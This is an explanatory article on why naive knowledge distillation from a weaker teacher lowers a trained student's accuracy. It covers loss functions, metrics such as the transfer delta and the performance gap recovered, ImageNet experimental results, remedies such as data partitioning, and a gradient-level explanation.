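# Why naive distillation from a weaker teacher degrades a stronger student

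## Distillation, and what changes when the student is already the better model

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it when a large network does a task well but is too expensive to run for millions of users. They train a small network to imitate the large one, and the small network often performs better than it would have without the teacher. Imitation pulls the student towards the teacher's level, so it helps when the teacher is the better model. A trained student that copies a less accurate teacher usually loses accuracy, because it loses some answers it had right and learns some of the teacher's mistakes.

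The idea of distillation goes back to 2006, when Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil, in *Model Compression*, trained a single small model to imitate a large ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are averaged). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its current name and usual form.

### The matching loss

A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and computes one raw score for each class it can choose from. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

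$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $q_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising $T$ flattens the probabilities without changing their order. Suppose a photograph of a BMW produces logits of 8 for "car", 3 for "garbage truck" and −2 for "carrot". At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At $T=5$ they are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

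The example of the BMW, the garbage truck and the carrot comes from Hinton and colleagues (the logits here are made up). The true label only identifies the picture as a car. The teacher's probabilities, called soft targets, also show that a car looks much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. At $T=1$, the probabilities for the garbage truck and the carrot are too small to have much effect on training, so the method raises the temperature for both models while the student learns and returns it to 1 afterwards.

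Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the student's output is from its target and that the training procedure pushes down by adjusting the student's weights. For distillation the standard choice is the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution $q$ and the student's distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Hinton and colleagues wrote their loss as a cross-entropy instead, but the difference between the two is a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so both push the student's weights in the same direction. Averaging over the training inputs gives the matching loss:

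$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{T^2}{n} \sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x) \,\|\, p(x)\big)$$

with $n$ inputs $x$, and with both distributions taken at temperature $T$. The factor $T^2$ is there because the gradients (the signals that tell the procedure how to change each weight) shrink roughly as $1/T^2$ when the temperature rises. At very high temperatures, and with each model's logits centred on zero, the whole thing reduces to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits, an approach that Hinton and colleagues credit to Caruana's group.

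The same scheme applies to a language model, which is in effect a classifier that repeatedly chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary. The matching loss compares teacher and student at every position in the text.

True labels appear nowhere in this loss. Where they exist, one can add them:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{match}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{true}}$$

$L_{\text{true}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the true labels or, for a language model, on the actual next token, and $\alpha$ is the mixing weight. At $\alpha = 0$ the student trains only on $L_{\text{true}}$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it trains only on the teacher's outputs. The notation follows *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026), which studies distillation in language model pretraining. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2023), which studies trained image classifiers,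 writes $\lambda$ for the mixing weight and puts the student's distribution first in the KL divergence. The two orders generally give different values when the distributions differ, but both are zero only when the distributions match exactly. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the soft targets, which is sensible if one trusts the teacher.

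"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained by itself made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it also had to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the data used for distillation. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after a single parameter was raised, its bias towards answering "3", which had been far too low. Whatever it had learned about 3s came from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. Soft targets can therefore transfer a teacher's way of generalising to inputs that played no part in the distillation, which is a concern when the teacher is poor.

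### A trained student and a weaker teacher

The small network in those experiments began untrained, and its teacher was better than anything it could have become alone. Both conditions became standard in the field. Roth and colleagues point out that standard distillation frameworks assume an untrained student, and Lu and Liu describe the belief that a stronger teacher yields a better student as a long-standing assumption. An untrained student has no knowledge to lose, so if the teacher is wrong about some input, the student learns a wrong answer where it previously had no answer.

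In the weak-teacher case, the student has already finished training, and the teacher scores lower than the student on the same task. "Weaker" and "stronger" refer to accuracy on the task before distillation, regardless of model size. For example, Roth and colleagues used a ConvNeXt with 50 million parameters that scores 84.57% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and an XCiT with 189 million parameters that scores 82.89%. The ConvNeXt is the stronger model even though it is smaller.

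Naive distillation trains the student to match the teacher on every input, without checking whether the teacher is right or protecting what the student already knew. In the pure case, the teacher's targets have a mixing weight of 1, so the true labels are not used. Lowering the weight lets the true labels partly counteract the teacher's errors, but the wrong targets stay in the loss. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) gave an early criticism in *Positive-Congruent Training*, arguing that a model should imitate a reference model only where the reference is correct, whereas ordinary distillation keeps the two close everywhere.

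One reason to try a weaker teacher is that two models with similar average accuracy can be right about different things. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, but their predictions differed on 10.4% of the images. Roth and colleagues found that even teachers up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the student were right on about 2% of images that the student got wrong. That is a lot for a strong classifier, since further gains are usually small and hard to achieve. Developers of the largest models may also have no better teacher, because the best one available often belongs to the previous generation, as Lu and Liu note.

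The other reason comes from AI safety. Developers now shape the behaviour of language models largely by having people rate outputs and training the models to produce more of what they rate highly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when models produce work that people can no longer judge, such as a million lines of very complicated code. People would then be the weaker supervisors of a stronger model. Nobody can yet run that experiment in full, so Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human and trained a much larger one on its labels. They wanted to know whether the large model would merely imitate its supervisor, errors included, or do better than its labels.

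### Measuring what the student gains and loses

The two lines of work measure success differently, and it is easy to misread one in terms of the other.

Roth and colleagues use the transfer delta, the student's accuracy after distillation minus its accuracy before:

$$\Delta_{\text{transfer}} = \text{acc}_{\text{after}} - \text{acc}_{\text{before}}$$

A student whose accuracy falls from 82% to 79% has a transfer delta of −3 points. This is a net figure, so it can hide large changes that cancel out. If a student improves on birds and gets worse on tools by the same amount, its transfer delta is zero. For this reason, *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026), which trains one student on a succession of teachers, measures forgetting separately for each domain, as the drop from the student's previous best accuracy in that domain.

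To see what there is to gain and lose in the first place, one compares teacher and student input by input before distillation begins. A positive flip is an input that only the teacher gets right. A negative flip is an input that only the student gets right. (Yan and colleagues use the same words for something slightly different, the changes between an old version of a model and its replacement.) Here is an invented case with 1,000 photographs:

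| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Student right** | 740 | 80 (negative flips) |
| **Student wrong** | 30 (positive flips) | 150 |

The student scores 82% and the teacher 77%, a difference of 50 photographs. That difference is the number of negative flips (80 photographs that only the student gets right) minus the number of positive flips (30 that only the teacher gets right). A weaker teacher therefore always has more negative flips than positive ones, however many of the student's errors it could correct. If distillation transferred only the 30 positive flips, the student would reach 85%. If the student became a perfect copy of the teacher, it would gain 30 correct answers, lose 80 and finish at 77%.

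Burns and colleagues measure something else. They take the accuracy of the weak supervisor, the accuracy of the strong model after training on the supervisor's labels, and a ceiling, which is the accuracy the same strong model reaches when it trains on true labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{student}} - \text{acc}_{\text{supervisor}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{acc}_{\text{supervisor}}}$$

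If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

This formula does not include the student's accuracy before distillation. The transfer delta measures the change from that starting accuracy, while PGR measures where the student falls between its supervisor and a ceiling, so the same training run can look like a success on one and a failure on the other. In the earlier example, the student starts at 82% and the teacher is at 77%. If the student had already been fully trained on true labels, 82% would also be the ceiling. A drop to 79% would then give a PGR of 0.4, because the student still beats its teacher, and a transfer delta of −3, because it is less accurate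 than before. For any student that starts at the ceiling, every PGR below 1 is a loss of accuracy.

The students that Burns and colleagues used were pretrained language models that had not yet been trained on the task, so a PGR of 0.4 could well be a real gain over where they began. They were stronger in that they could outperform their supervisors after training on true labels, which is not quite how a finished image classifier is stronger. These students mostly beat their supervisors, which does not contradict the losses that Roth and colleagues found.

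Descriptions of PGR tend to obscure whether the student got worse. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains a score of 0 as the strong model showing "no improvement at all", because it performs only as well as its weak teacher. For a model that started above its teacher, a score of 0 would be a serious decline. On the same pair of small models, the study reported scores of 0.23 for the best method that two human researchers had tuned and 0.97 for a method developed by copies of the language model Claude. These scores measure how close the student came to the ceiling, and a further number is needed to show whether it lost anything in training. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes a related distinction in a mathematical setting. A student can beat the combined labels it learned from, beat the best single supervisor, or match a student trained on clean labels,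 and none of these implies the others. Whether the student beats its own performance before training is a separate test from all three.

### Two ways to lose a correct answer

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on something new. It happens because the same weights store old and new learning, so a change that improves one answer can worsen another.

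Roth and colleagues attribute the losses in their experiments to catastrophic forgetting and describe the student's existing knowledge as being overwritten. Their description combines two different effects, overwriting and interference. In overwriting, the student loses a correct answer because the teacher's target for that input, or for similar inputs, was wrong. For example, in an app that names fruit from photographs, the student might correctly label unripe lemons, which are green, while the teacher labels them limes. After distillation, the student labels them limes too. In interference, the student loses an answer that the teacher did not contradict, because of updates made for other inputs. While learning to label green lemons as limes, the student might also change weights that it uses to judge the colour of every fruit, and start labelling green apples as pears even though the teacher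 was never wrong about apples.

The transfer delta doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of loss. Telling them apart requires checking the teacher's outputs on each input the student stopped getting right, and on similar inputs. Some cases will remain unclear because "similar" has no precise boundary. The distinction still matters because the two losses need different fixes. Better targets would have prevented the errors on lemons. But even with a perfectly accurate teacher, the student could still have lost its correct answers on apples if the updates were large enough and the training data contained no apples to preserve those answers.

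Naive distillation from a weaker teacher typically leaves the student less accurate than it was before, but still somewhat better than its teacher.

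## The measured drop when trained image classifiers copy weaker ones

Roth and colleagues presented the most thorough measurement of this loss at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They tried to improve trained image classifiers by having them learn from one another, regardless of which model was better. Ordinary distillation, the obvious method, made most of the students worse.

The weaker teachers correctly classified some images that the student got wrong. Roth and colleagues compared 466 random pairs drawn from 301 public ImageNet models and found about 2% of these positive flips for much weaker teachers. A teacher with random weights gave only about 0.03%. The weaker the teacher, the more its positive flips were concentrated in a few classes, which tended to be related in meaning. A poor classifier might, for instance, be unusually good at telling terriers apart.

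### Four hundred pairs on a tenth of ImageNet

The main experiment distilled each of 20 trained teachers, with accuracies from 71.6% to 86.6%, into each of 20 trained students. Each run used a tenth of the training set, 130 images for each of the 1,000 classes, and lasted 20 epochs (passes through the data), which made the 400 runs feasible. The students were then tested on the standard ImageNet validation images. The success rate is the share of teachers that improved a student's accuracy.

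Plain distillation, with no true labels in the loss, had a success rate of 32.5%. Adding the ordinary loss on true labels raised the median rate across students only slightly above 40%. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right class to the others, raised the rate to 54%, but students still consistently lost accuracy when learning from weaker teachers and gained less from stronger ones.

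These rates cover all 400 pairs, but by the accuracies Roth and colleagues list, the teacher was weaker than the student in only 186 of them. With a failure rate of two thirds, many students must also have failed to gain from a stronger teacher. The small training set may be part of the reason, since training a finished network for 20 passes over a tenth of its old data could make it worse whatever the targets are. On the full dataset, stronger teachers nearly always helped.

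Roth and colleagues also looked for settings that would avoid the loss. On 33 random pairs, they tried learning rates (the size of each weight update) from 0.01 down to 0.00001. The best was usually 0.0001, but the average transfer delta was negative at every rate. A very low temperature of 0.1 limited the damage from weaker teachers but also kept students from learning much from stronger ones. The mixing weight worked better high for stronger teachers and low for weaker ones, which makes it hard to set when nobody knows in advance which model is better, the situation the study was designed for.

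Changes to the loss did little. Matching only the teacher's ten most probable classes, instead of all 1,000, improved the transfer delta by 0.2 points on average over six pairs. Replacing the KL divergence with a cross-entropy between the two models' outputs made the delta 1.2 points worse over 60 pairs. The two losses are not equivalent here because Roth and colleagues put the student's distribution first in the KL divergence.

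### The drop on the full dataset

The cleaner test of a weaker teacher used all of ImageNet's training images, with eight students and four teachers. The table shows the transfer delta of plain distillation for each pair, in percentage points. The number after each model's name is its accuracy before distillation.

| Student | VOLO-D2 (85.19%) | SWSL-ResNeXt101 (84.29%) | ResMLP-36 (79.77%) | CoaT-lite-mini (79.09%) |
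|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (84.57%) | +0.41 | +0.23 | −1.10 | −1.57 |
| XCiT-P16 (82.89%) | +1.40 | +0.95 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| ResNetV2 (82.80%) | +0.11 | +0.34 | −0.23 | −0.56 |
| PiT-B (82.44%) | +1.42 | +1.16 | −0.24 | −0.74 |
| Mixer-B16 (82.30%) | +0.22 | +0.32 | −0.64 | −1.07 |
| SeNet154 (81.23%) | −0.07 | +0.38 | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| ResMLP-24 (80.76%) | +0.43 | +0.58 | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| PiT-XS (78.19%) | +0.43 | +0.54 | +0.14 | −0.71 |

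ResMLP-36 and CoaT-lite-mini were weaker than every student except PiT-XS, and the student lost accuracy in all 14 of those pairings. The only other weaker teacher was SWSL-ResNeXt101 when paired with ConvNeXt. It was only 0.28 points behind ConvNeXt, which gained 0.23 points. Across all 32 pairs, the student lost accuracy in 14 of the 15 with a weaker teacher and gained accuracy in 15 of the 17 with a stronger one.

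The comparison along each row is the most informative. ConvNeXt started from the same weights each time and trained on the same images for 20 epochs. It gained 0.41 points with VOLO-D2's outputs as targets and lost 1.57 points with CoaT-lite-mini's, so further training alone can't explain the difference.

Most of the drops are small, and none looks like a collapse. They average about 0.6 percentage points over the 14 pairs in which the student lost accuracy, and only three exceed one point. ConvNeXt's drop of 1.57 points, or about 785 of the 50,000 validation images, is still a real setback for a model at this level.

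The students also kept most of their lead over their teachers. ConvNeXt began 4.80 percentage points above ResMLP-36 and lost 1.10, finishing at 83.47%, 3.70 points ahead. With ConvNeXt's original accuracy as the ceiling, that is a performance gap recovered of 0.77. Across the 14 pairs, the students lost about a fifth of their lead, with individual shares ranging from 8% to 33%.

The accuracy gap does not predict the loss well. CoaT-lite-mini is only 0.68 points less accurate than ResMLP-36, yet every student in the table did worse after copying it than after copying ResMLP-36. The seven students that were stronger than both teachers lost an average of 0.77 points with CoaT-lite-mini and 0.45 with ResMLP-36. Even PiT-XS, which started out 0.90 points less accurate than CoaT-lite-mini, lost 0.71 points by copying it. Something other than its accuracy therefore makes CoaT-lite-mini a bad teacher,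 but the table can't be used to identify it.

Roth and colleagues give one figure per pair, with no repeated runs, and their tables don't fully agree. This table puts the drop for XCiT paired with ResMLP-36 at 0.55 points, while another implies 0.85. A drop as small as ResMLP-24's 0.16 therefore means little on its own. The conclusion depends on 14 of the 15 results going in the same direction.

The evidence for wider gaps than these is harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues grouped the 400 earlier pairs by the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, then plotted the average transfer delta of only the best quarter of each group, to keep outliers from distorting the plot. They interpreted the plot as showing that losses outweigh gains particularly when the teacher is weaker. Because the plot leaves out the worst three quarters of each group, the typical loss from a much weaker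 teacher must be worse than the plotted value, but the plot does not show by how much. They used the same best-quarter averages for 36 pairs on each of three smaller datasets (birds, cars and a mixed collection of objects) and report results in line with those on ImageNet.

In another experiment, Roth and colleagues deliberately made the teachers unsuitable by training them further on infographics (drawn and annotated pictures), then distilled them into ordinary ImageNet students. Some of these teachers were 20 or 30 points less accurate than their students. Plain distillation lowered the students' accuracy substantially, by several points with the poorest teachers. This is probably the study's best evidence of how a very bad teacher affects a student, although the infographics changed the kind of errors the teachers made as well as their number.

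### Gains and losses behind the net figure

Because the transfer delta is a net figure, Roth and colleagues also plotted gains against losses, with one marker for each teacher-student pair. The vertical axis shows the share of knowledge the student gained, and the horizontal axis shows the share of earlier knowledge it lost. Gains and losses are equal for pairs on the diagonal.

Students with weaker teachers did learn from them, but most lost more than they gained. The gains and losses were also much larger than the net changes. For students built as transformers (networks that divide the picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other), losses under plain distillation ran up to roughly 8% and gains up to roughly 4%. A net drop of a point or less can therefore hide several times as many changed answers, which matters to anyone who relies on the model for particular classes.

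Contrastive distillation did more damage than ordinary distillation. It trains the student to match the teacher's internal representation of an image, which is the list of numbers a network computes before it chooses a class. Roth and colleagues tried two versions. The first trained the student to give similar representations to any two images that the teacher represented similarly. The second moved the student's representation of an image closer to the teacher's, and further from the teacher's representations of other classes. Both added about as much new knowledge as ordinary distillation but erased far more of the old, and most teachers left the student worse than before. These methods work well when the student is untrained.

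They also trained three students on several teachers in turn, with 20 epochs for each teacher. If the knowledge from each teacher had accumulated, a student trained on three teachers should have outperformed the same student trained on only the best of the three. The table shows the transfer deltas for plain distillation.

| Student | Average over single teachers | Best single teacher | Three teachers in turn |
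|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-P16 | +0.47 | +1.31 | +0.48 |
| Twins | −0.04 | +0.63 | +0.01 |
| PiT-B | +0.69 | +1.39 | +0.80 |

Students distilled from three teachers in turn did about as well as those distilled from an average single teacher, and much worse than those distilled from the best one. Roth and colleagues conclude that plain distillation replaces the student's knowledge with the current teacher's, so each new teacher undoes what the last one contributed. The finding extends beyond weak teachers, since two of the three here were stronger than all of these students. Students lost what they had just learned from a good teacher as readily as what they had started with. Distilling three copies of the student separately and averaging their weights worked better than the sequence, but still fell short of the best single teacher.

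### Which students lost most

Roth and colleagues found that larger students learned new knowledge more easily and kept more of the old. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters and so build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, were the most prone to losing existing knowledge. The comparisons were between students that were close on two of three properties (size, accuracy and type of architecture) and differed on the third. They come from runs on the one-tenth subset of ImageNet that used one of the remedies described below, so they show how students differ when a remedy is already protecting their existing knowledge.

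The full-dataset results for plain distillation show a less clear pattern. ConvNeXt, a convolutional student, lost the most accuracy, but it also started with the most. The other two convolutional students, SeNet154 and ResNetV2, lost less to the weaker teachers than XCiT did, and XCiT is a transformer with 189 million parameters, against 26 million for ResNetV2. The convolutional students did clearly gain less. Distillation from VOLO-D2 added 1.4 points to XCiT and to PiT-B, the larger transformers, but at most 0.41 to any of the three convolutional students. Because the eight students differ in several ways at once, these results can't show which property is responsible.

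### Two remedies that test the cause

If students lose accuracy because training makes them forget what they already knew, then limiting how much they change should reduce the drop, even with the same teachers. Roth and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, using ideas from continual learning, the study of how networks learn new things without forgetting old ones.

The first is weight interpolation. Training keeps two copies of the student's weights, a fast copy that learns in the ordinary way and a slow copy that follows it at a distance:

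$$\theta_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow \tau\,\theta_{\text{slow}} + (1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{fast}}$$

With $\tau = 0.9999$, the slow copy moves one ten-thousandth of the way towards the fast one every second training step, so it stays near the original student. The loss still contained the teacher's outputs and the true labels, but the success rate rose from just above 40% to 80%. This is good evidence that the damage depends heavily on how far the weights move. It does not separate overwriting from interference, though, because a student that moves less also copies fewer of its teacher's mistakes. The method also holds the student back equally on every image, including those the teacher classifies better, so students gained less from stronger teachers and from teachers whose knowledge was concentrated in a few classes.

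The second remedy, data partitioning, leaves the weights free and changes the targets. Before training, one saves a frozen copy of the student. For each image, whichever of the two models gives the higher probability to the true class supplies the target:

$$\text{target}(x) = \begin{cases} q(x) & \text{if } q_y(x) > s_y(x) \\ s(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's distribution, $s$ is the frozen student's, and $y$ is the true class. The student learns from the teacher where the teacher gives the true class a higher probability than the student does, and everywhere else it is trained to keep its earlier predictions. The success rate on the 400 pairs rose to 92.5%. On full ImageNet, 31 of the 32 pairs improved, and the other lost only 0.05 points. ConvNeXt, which had lost 1.10 and 1.57 points when learning from its two weakest teachers, now gained 0.26 and 0.12 from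 them.

Roth and colleagues also tested whether the method needs true labels to decide which model supplies the target. In a version without labels, the target comes from whichever model is more confident in its own top answer. This version again improved 31 of the 32 pairs. It took the target from the teacher for 72% of the positive flips and only 9% of the negative flips, so confidence was a decent proxy for correctness. It also kept the full benefit of strong teachers. PiT-B gained 1.59 points from VOLO-D2, compared with 1.42 under plain distillation and 0.86 under the version that used labels.

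The teachers and images were the same as before, so most of the harm must have come from the targets on images where the teacher was less reliable than the student. For those images, data partitioning both removes the teacher's poor targets, which prevents overwriting, and makes the student rehearse its old answers, which prevents interference. Roth and colleagues don't report a run that left those images out, which would have shown how much each effect contributes.

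After distillation, the share of images that only the teacher got right fell by 0.16 to 0.74 percentage points for each student, averaged over the four teachers, while the share that only the student got right changed by at most 0.13 points. The gains came almost entirely from images that only the teacher had gotten right, and the students lost very little accuracy on images that only they had gotten right.

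With data partitioning, students finally gained more from several teachers in turn than from the best single one. Twins gained 0.65 points from three teachers, against 0.26 from the best single teacher, and PiT-B gained 1.04 against 0.86. The difference for XCiT was negligible (0.97 against 0.93). Forgetting still increased with each new teacher as the weights moved further from their starting values, and it increased disproportionately when the strongest teacher came first.

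### A follow-up, and a control that nobody ran

*Simplifying Knowledge Transfer in Pretrained Models* (Jain, Karthik and Gandhi, 2025) built directly on this work but did not measure the drop again. It left plain distillation out of its comparison, citing the finding that plain distillation harms students with weaker or similar teachers.

They did repeat data partitioning with labels, on 11 pairs of ImageNet models, with each model in a pair taking a turn as the student. All 22 students improved, by 0.04 to 0.97 points, including the 11 whose teacher was the weaker model. Four combinations of student and teacher appear in both papers, and the changes agree to within 0.01 points. For example, SeNet154 gained 0.48 points from CoaT-lite-mini in both. This agreement is close given that the two groups used different training settings, and it makes the remedy one of the better-supported results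 in this area.

Jain and colleagues then let both models learn at the same time. On each image, the model with more confidence in the true class teaches the other, and the roles can change as the two improve. Both models also train on the true labels. This method did better than data partitioning in 19 of the 22 cases. Among students with a weaker partner, ViT-B, a transformer with 79.2% accuracy, gained the most, improving by about 1.4 points when paired with ViT-T (75.5%). It gained less, about 1.2 points, from ViT-S, which is more accurate than ViT-T (78.8%). This fits the earlier finding that a teacher's accuracy poorly predicts what a student can learn from it.

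Neither group reports what happens when a student trains for another 20 epochs on the true labels alone. The lowest mixing weight that Roth and colleagues tried in plain distillation was 0.05, so the teacher always had some influence. The missing comparison matters because more training on true labels may itself harm a finished classifier. Roth and colleagues got their best results with data partitioning when they left out the label loss, and Jain and colleagues saw accuracy decline when they added it back.

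Without that control, zero may be the wrong baseline for the transfer delta. If 20 more epochs on the true labels would have lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by half a point, then nearly half of its 1.10-point drop with ResMLP-36 as the teacher would be due to retraining. If the extra epochs might instead have helped slightly, the weaker teacher did more harm than the table shows. However, the control would shift every figure in ConvNeXt's row by the same amount, so it would not change the 1.98-point gap between the runs with VOLO-D2 and CoaT-lite-mini, which differed only in the teacher.

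## What the matching loss asks of a student that is already better

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are equal, so the matching loss reaches its minimum only when the student gives the teacher's exact probabilities on every training input. A student that also did this on new inputs would give all the teacher's answers, right and wrong, and so have the teacher's accuracy. If ConvNeXt (84.57%) matched its teacher CoaT-lite-mini (79.09%) this way, its accuracy would fall by 5.48 percentage points.

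Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a student can only outperform its teacher by failing to match it. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to copy another network of the same design, and added synthetic images to the training data. With more synthetic images, the student agreed with its teacher more often, and its test accuracy fell from above the teacher's towards the teacher's level. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, the student's accuracy rose slightly as agreement increased.

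Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, prove an inequality that expresses this:

$$\big|\,\text{err}_{\text{student}} - \text{err}_{\text{teacher}}\,\big| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here err measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones, KL is the average divergence between student and teacher, and $C$ is a constant. As training lowers the divergence, the student's error has to move closer to the teacher's. Yao and colleagues studied how far a pretrained student can improve on a weak supervisor, which the inequality limits, but it also limits how much of its lead a student can keep when it starts ahead of its teacher.

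In practice, students stop well short of a perfect match. Stanton and colleagues found that students often disagreed with their teachers even on the training images, and even when both networks had the same design, mainly because the optimisation is hard. The weakened students in the ImageNet experiments lost only about a fifth of their lead. We can therefore predict the direction of the change from the minimum of the loss, but not its size. Agreement alone doesn't determine how well a student performs either, because two students can agree with a teacher equally often while copying different answers. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

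### Counting the answers gained and lost

The transfer delta is always the share of inputs the student newly gets right minus the share it newly gets wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that nothing changes on the inputs where teacher and student were both right or both wrong. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{transfer}} = a\,P - b\,N$$

where $P$ is the share of positive flips, $N$ is the share of negative flips, $a$ is the fraction of the positive flips on which the student adopts the teacher's correct answer, and $b$ is the fraction of the negative flips on which it loses its own.

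Jain and colleagues give enough figures to work this out for two real models. ViT-S scores 78.8% on the ImageNet validation images and ViT-T scores 75.5%, and both are right on 70.9% of them. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | ViT-T right | ViT-T wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **ViT-S right** | 70.9% | 7.9% |
| **ViT-S wrong** | 4.6% | 16.6% |

If ViT-S copied ViT-T perfectly, it would lose 3.4 points, the full gap between them. If it adopted half of the teacher's corrections and half of its errors, it would lose 1.7. To break even, it would have to adopt corrections about 1.7 times as readily as errors, because there are 1.7 times as many errors. For example, it would gain about 0.2 points if it adopted 40% of the corrections and 20% of the errors. These figures are calculated, because Jain and colleagues did not run plain distillation on this pair. When they used data partitioning, ViT-S gained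 0.34 points from ViT-T.

The required ratio is above one for every weaker teacher, and it grows quickly with the gap. Roth and colleagues found 2% positive flips for teachers 20 points behind. Such a pair would have about 22% negative flips, so the student would have to be 11 times as likely to adopt the teacher's corrections as its errors.

The simplification also favors distillation. ViT-S and ViT-T both classify 70.9% of images correctly, and if interference made ViT-S misclassify 1% of those, its accuracy would fall by another 0.7 points. Offsetting that loss would take about 16% of all the corrections ViT-T could provide.

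### How an update turns a right answer into a wrong one

Nothing in the matching loss makes a student more ready to adopt corrections than errors. This is easiest to see from the gradient. At a temperature of 1, the part of the KL divergence that depends on the student is $-\sum_j q_j \log p_j$, where $q$ is the teacher's distribution and $p$ the student's. The softmax gives $\log p_j = z_j - \log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$, and the teacher's probabilities add up to one, so the loss on one input is

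$$L = -\sum_j q_j z_j + \log \sum_k \exp(z_k) + \text{constant}$$

Differentiating with respect to the student's logit for class $i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i$$

The gradient of the matching loss with respect to each logit is the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues derive the general form, which has an extra factor of $1/T$. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the logit falls when the student gives the class more probability than the teacher does and rises when the student gives it less, whether or not the teacher is right.

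This example uses the green lemon again, with three possible answers and invented probabilities. The student is right and the teacher is wrong. The table shows the result of subtracting the full gradient from the student's logits twice.

| | Lemon | Lime | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Student at the start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Student after one step | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
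| Student after two steps | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

The first gradient is +0.4 for lemon, −0.4 for lime and 0 for pear, so the lemon logit falls by 0.4 and the lime logit rises by 0.4. After the second step, the student answers lime. The loss has fallen from 0.41 to 0.05, so the training log would show steady progress. Real training adjusts weights instead of logits and takes far smaller steps, but on this image it pushes the student in the same direction.

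An untrained student starts at about one third for each fruit. It also learns to answer lime on the green lemon, but it had no correct answer to lose. If the next photograph is a ripe yellow lemon, the teacher gives lemon a probability of 0.8 and the other two fruits 0.1 each. The untrained student's gradient for lemon is −0.47, which pushes it strongly towards the right answer. A trained student that already gives lemon 0.8 has a gradient of almost zero and learns almost nothing. The untrained student can therefore learn from all the teacher's correct answers, most of which the trained student already gives.

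In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) measured how much an untrained network can gain from a weaker teacher. A ResNet18 reached 75.87% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when trained on the true labels alone, and 77.28% when also trained on the outputs of a MobileNetV2 that scored 68.38%. This was not pure distillation, because the labels stayed in the loss, and the gain is measured against training on labels alone.

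For a trained student, the gradient is largest where the two models disagree most, which is also where a weaker teacher is least reliable. The teacher, ViT-T, is right on 75.5% of the validation images. On the 12.5% where exactly one of the two models is right, ViT-T is right only 37% of the time, and the updates on the other 63% push the student, ViT-S, away from a correct answer. Any weaker teacher is right on less than half of such images, because on all the others the two models are either both right or both wrong.

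A teacher's uncertainty doesn't protect the student much. If the student gives lemon a probability of 0.95 and an unsure teacher gives it 0.35, the gradient for lemon is 0.6, larger than in the table. The loss therefore pushes the student to become less confident too. This discards useful information, because in the experiments by Roth and colleagues the more confident of the two models was usually right.

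### What true labels add

With true labels in the loss, the gradients of the two parts add up. Write $y$ for the label as a distribution, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. At a temperature of 1 the combined gradient for class $i$ is

$$\alpha\,(p_i - q_i) + (1-\alpha)(p_i - y_i) = p_i - \big[\alpha\,q_i + (1-\alpha)\,y_i\big]$$

The student is therefore matching a single target, the blend in square brackets. Yuan and colleagues derive the same result from the losses. The blend gives the true class a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ and every other class at most $\alpha$. If the mixing weight $\alpha$ is below one half, the true class has the highest probability whatever the teacher's output.

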